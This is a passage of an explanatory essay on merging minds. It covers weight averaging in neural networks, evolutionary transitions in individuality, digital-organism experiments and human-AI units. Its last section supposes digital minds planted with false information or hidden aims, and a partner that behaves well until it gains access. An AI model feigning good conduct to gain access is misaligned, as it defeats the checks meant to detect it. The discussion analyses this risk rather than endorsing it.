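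Koch later gave a more definite account of when two minds would become one. He favours integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how strongly a system's parts affect one another as a whole. In *The Feeling of Life Itself* (2019), he imagines adding artificial fibres between two brains. Once the pair becomes more integrated than either brain alone, the theory predicts that one new mind abruptly replaces the two. But the theory also implies that ordinary digital computers have almost no consciousness, whatever program they run, so it gives little support to the idea that digital minds could merge.

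### Averaging two neural networks

People already merge AI systems in one limited way, by combining their weights. In Song and Zheng (2026), *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, the simplest method is to average two models of the same design, number by number:

θ_merged = (θ_A + θ_B) / 2

A merged model takes no more computing power to run than either of its parent models, and merged models have reached the top of public rankings. Merging works best when both parents are fine-tuned versions of the same earlier model, which means developers trained each one a little further from the same starting weights.

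Such models are close together, because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. If E is a model's error and K measures how sharply the error can curve as the weights change, then

E(θ_merged) − [E(θ_A) + E(θ_B)] / 2 ≤ (K / 8) · ‖θ_A − θ_B‖²

The left side is the damage from averaging, and ‖θ_A − θ_B‖ is the distance between the parents. Halving the distance cuts the maximum damage to a quarter.

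The models also inherit the same internal layout. If the 500th unit in some layer of the ancestor responded to French words, it probably still does in both descendants, so averaging the models combines units that have the same function.

Networks that started from different random weights do not have a common layout. Suppose a tiny network receives two positive numbers, x and y, and must output x − y. In network A, the first hidden unit passes on x, which the output adds, and the second passes on y, which the output subtracts. Network B does the same with the two units in the opposite order, and both networks are always correct. Averaging their weights gives a network in which each hidden unit passes on half of x plus half of y. The output multiplies each of these by the average of +1 and −1, which is zero, so the merged network outputs zero for every input.

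The number of possible layouts grows very fast with layer size. A network with two hidden layers of ten units each can have its units arranged in (10!)², or about 13 trillion, orders without changing what it does. Language models have thousands of units in a layer.

Researchers can sometimes merge two networks by finding which units correspond, reordering one network to match the other, and averaging them. The averaged signals can still come out at the wrong strength and need correcting. In *Model Merging*, Crisostomi (2026) developed a method for merging several networks that started from different random weights. If researchers match network A to B, B to C and C back to A, small errors can leave a unit in a different place from where it began. Crisostomi's method prevents this by mapping every network to one shared layout.

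These networks had learned the same task, so their units probably did similar jobs. Reordering the units can't help when one network has learned something that has no counterpart in the other. Song and Zheng cite evidence that simple averaging fails between models that rely on fundamentally different features of their input.

Mergers within a family can fail too. *Will it Merge?* (January 2026) reports that when developers merge fine-tuned models, some keep much more of what they learned than others, and that the knowledge already in their common ancestor is a key predictor. *Demystifying Mergeability*, published the same month by a different team, reports that success also depends on the particular pair and the method, and that a property that helps with one method can do harm with another.

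Developers can search for good combinations by producing many mergers and keeping the best. Crisostomi describes a system that tests mergers with up to 50 times less computation, and reports using it to transfer mathematical skills between languages. This kind of search is artificial selection, because people choose the tests.

Sexual reproduction depends on common ancestry in a similar way. A child can combine its parents' genes because both parents inherited nearly the same genes in nearly the same order, while distant species cannot interbreed. Albert's and Bob's brains would be more like separately trained networks, because no neuron in Bob's brain corresponds exactly to a given neuron in Albert's. The easiest mergers may often be the least valuable. Two copies of Albert that had lived apart for a week would be much easier to merge than Albert and Bob, but they would have only a week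 of separate experience to share.

Separately developed minds could still learn to communicate. Sotala and Valpola suggest that exocortices could have a standard interface, which each mind would learn once and could then use with strangers, as people use a language. This would let minds exchange thoughts without making their internal layouts the same, and so without merging them.

### How separate organisms became one

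In biology, separate replicators have merged without an engineer. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of transition in individuality. In a fraternal transition, relatives stay together, as cells did when they formed animals. In an egalitarian transition, unrelated partners join, as two microbes did when they formed the ancestor of all complex cells.

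Joining has to bring some advantage. Rainey imagines single-celled organisms in a pond with too little oxygen. Cells that attach to a reed can grow at the surface, where oxygen is plentiful, and their descendants form a mat around the reed. Eventually the mat becomes too heavy and dies, and a cell from another mat colonises the reed. Mats vary, reproduce and resemble their parent mats, so natural selection can act on them. The spacing of the reeds gives the mats a way to reproduce, so the cells did not have to evolve one first. Rainey calls this ecological scaffolding.

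A cell that divides too fast outcompetes its neighbours but shortens the life of the mat they form. Cancer is the same conflict within an animal. When a new group starts from a single cell, its members are close relatives and have little to gain at one another's expense. If that first cell is a cheat, its whole group suffers, and selection between groups can remove the cheat.

With unrelated partners, shared reproduction does much of this work. Suppose that for every offspring a merged unit produces, one of its components gets one copy inside the offspring and s copies elsewhere. A cheating version doubles its copies elsewhere but costs the unit 40% of its offspring. Cheating pays if

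0.6 + 2s > 1 + s

which means s > 0.4. A component that can reproduce only with the unit has s = 0 and loses by cheating. The viruses that infected worms could also spread through other files, so they had much less reason, in evolutionary terms, to spare the worm.

Rainey reports an experiment with red and green bacteria that were otherwise almost identical, though the green ones grew faster. Researchers started 60 mixed communities. Every 48 hours they kept 30 and used samples of about 100 cells from each to start two new ones. When they chose the 30 at random, green bacteria had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities closest to an equal mix, both colours survived.

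Selection on whole communities can therefore outweigh an advantage within them. But the researchers did the selecting, and the communities' colour mix was poorly inherited. Even if both colours had grown equally fast, about 3.5% of 100-cell samples from an equal mix would have contained fewer than 40 or more than 60 red cells by chance.

### Transitions inside computers

In a simulation that Rainey cites, the two types could evolve how strongly each affected the other's growth. When communities were selected for a particular mix, the types evolved to correct a bad starting ratio as the community grew. This improved inheritance, because new communities resembled their parents more closely. The types kept correcting the ratio after selection on communities ended.

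Researchers have also seen parts of a transition in digital organisms. Goldsby and colleagues (2012), in *Task-switching costs promote the evolution of division of labor and shifts in individuality*, evolved groups of Avida programs and imposed a delay whenever a program switched tasks. As this delay increased, more groups evolved specialists. In many cases a program could no longer perform its tasks alone and needed signals or results from other members of its group.

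In *Toward Open-Ended Fraternal Transitions in Individuality*, Moreno and Ofria (2019) built a world in which digital cells gathered resources faster if they coordinated. Many populations evolved groups in which cells shared resources and only some reproduced. Some cells evolved to destroy themselves after a harmful mutation, as damaged cells in animals often do. The researchers had designed the world to reward cooperation and written the basic strategies by hand, so evolution only had to adjust them.

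These experiments show that selection can turn programs into parts of a larger unit, at least when the environment favours it. The programs in the last experiment joined with relatives, which is the easier kind of transition. They were also very simple, so the results are weak evidence about whether two minds could become one subject. Limits on merging also prevented takeovers in BFF, but the merging pieces of code were only a few bytes long.

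### People and AI as one unit

The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg asked in *PNAS* in 2025 whether people and AI could go through such a transition together. In the opening pages, reprinted in Bownds's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), they imagine an AI spread across the world's institutions that learns from people and shapes what they do. This AI does not reproduce, but competition favours it because it persists and coordinates people well. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), people might eventually supply reproduction and energy while AI acted as the centre for information.

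An AI that never reproduces could change human evolution, as farming did, but it would not make people and AI a single evolving unit. Rainey largely accepts this in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), and describes two routes to such a unit that involve reproduction. In one, AI lineages that copy themselves form partnerships with people. In the other, children inherit AI from their parents. For example, a law might require every child to receive a device with a copy of what the parents' AI had learned.

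The inheritance route has a timing problem because a human generation lasts about 25 to 30 years, while companies replace their AI models every year or two. A child might grow up with the fifteenth successor of the parents' model. The family could pass on a record of its habits and preferences, but not the AI itself. If a few companies supply nearly everyone, most families will also have almost the same AI, so selection will have few differences to act on.

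Rainey's suggestion about businesses avoids the delay of waiting for human generations to pass. If a firm's routines and knowledge were stored in a portable AI system, someone could copy the system to a new site, where it would recruit and train staff. Firms that produced more offshoots would become more common. Franchise chains already reproduce in a similar way, although people still decide where to open the next branch.

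Hochberg calls such a transition neither abnormal nor "necessarily threatening", because earlier losses of autonomy led to more complex and stable forms of life. But a change that makes the whole more stable can be bad for one of its parts. Rainey warns that people could become like mitochondria, essential but subordinate, even though people created the AI.

Such a unit might also have no mind of its own. Shi (2026) argues in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that showing that a group thinks as a unit requires different evidence from showing that it reproduces as one. A beehive reproduces as a unit, but that does not show that the hive thinks. Shi describes five levels of integration between people and AI, from using a tool to sharing a memory of events that both can draw on and revise. Shi concludes that the most advanced level has not been established.

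### Why a filter also keeps out partners

Sotala and Valpola expect selection to favour merging among emulated minds. An emulation that earns more can pay for more copies, so even a small advantage at work could make one mind extremely common. If merged minds worked better, minds that didn't care about preserving their identity would spread. They compare these minds to bacteria, which they say readily accept any genes that help them reproduce.

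Bacteria's defences against viruses also destroy useful DNA, and a digital mind's filter could turn away good partners in the same way. Sotala and Valpola note that an enemy might create a mind with false information or hidden aims and send it to join a rival coalescence. A sincere mind and a planted one would both look foreign to the filter, and examining either closely would mean taking in some of its information.

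A merger is riskier than accepting one piece of code, because the partner gains access to so much. Suppose a good merger gives a lineage 20% more lasting copies and a trap cuts their number by 99%. If all the lineage's copies merge together, and p is the chance that the partner is a trap, repeated merging pays only if

1.2^(1−p) × 0.01^p > 1

This requires p to be below about 4%. If the copies instead merge separately with different partners, and a trap harms only the copy that accepts it, the lineage gains on average when

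1.2(1 − p) + 0.01p > 1

Now p can be as high as 17%. A mind that can send a single copy to try a merger can therefore accept weaker filters than one that must risk everything. The advantage disappears if the trap spreads from that copy to the others.

Selection would lower a filter further in three conditions:

- **The partners are close relatives.** A filter that recognises its own material will accept most of a relative's. Bacteria of one strain accept each other's tagged DNA in this way. Relatives also gain in evolutionary terms from each other's success. But a virus can acquire the tags, and a stolen signing key would let an attacker pass as a digital mind's copy.
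- **They can reproduce only together.** Each then loses if the other fails, as in the calculation of when cheating pays.
- **Something controls cheating.** In Tierra, the programs that came to rely on their neighbours were close relatives, and cheats still invaded them. Kinship had removed the filter without putting any other control in its place.

Existing partnerships meet these conditions to very different degrees.

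| Partners | Close relatives? | Reproduce only together? | What limits cheating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cells of one animal | Yes | Yes, through eggs and sperm | Controls on cell division, and the immune system |
| Mitochondrion and cell | No | Yes | The nucleus, and inheritance mostly from one parent |
| Worm and virus | No | No | Nothing inside the hybrid |
| Fine-tuned models that developers merge | Yes | No | Developers' tests |
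| Person and AI assistant | No | No | The company, the law and the user |

Mitochondria are an exception to the rule that unrelated organisms stay separate. Their ancestor was a free-living bacterium, and its host was an archaeon, from a very different group of microbes. The relationship was probably loose at first and may have been hostile. Once the bacterium lived inside the host and divided with it, neither could reproduce without the other, so natural selection favored cells in which the two cooperated.

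The host cell gained control because the bacterium that became the mitochondrion lost its independence. Most of the bacterium's genes disappeared or moved to the nucleus, and human mitochondria now have only 37. The cell makes most of the proteins mitochondria need, so a mitochondrion that left would die. In most animals, mitochondria come only from the mother. Rainey notes that if they came from both parents, two unrelated populations could compete inside the offspring, and harmful mutants could spread.

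The host could keep some of its defences while exchanging more with mitochondria, which still have their own membranes and take in most of their proteins through special channels. Similarly, one digital mind could run another with restricted powers and allow more exchange as the partner proved reliable. A partner could defeat this by behaving well only until it gained enough access, unless it also depended on the host to copy it.

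It would be hard for digital minds to merge without a designer. Bacteria live inside the cells of many insects, but only a handful of such partnerships in the history of life have made a microbe a permanent part of its host's cells. Programs could try far more combinations in far less time. But one program would first have to get inside another and survive there, and people design operating systems to prevent that.
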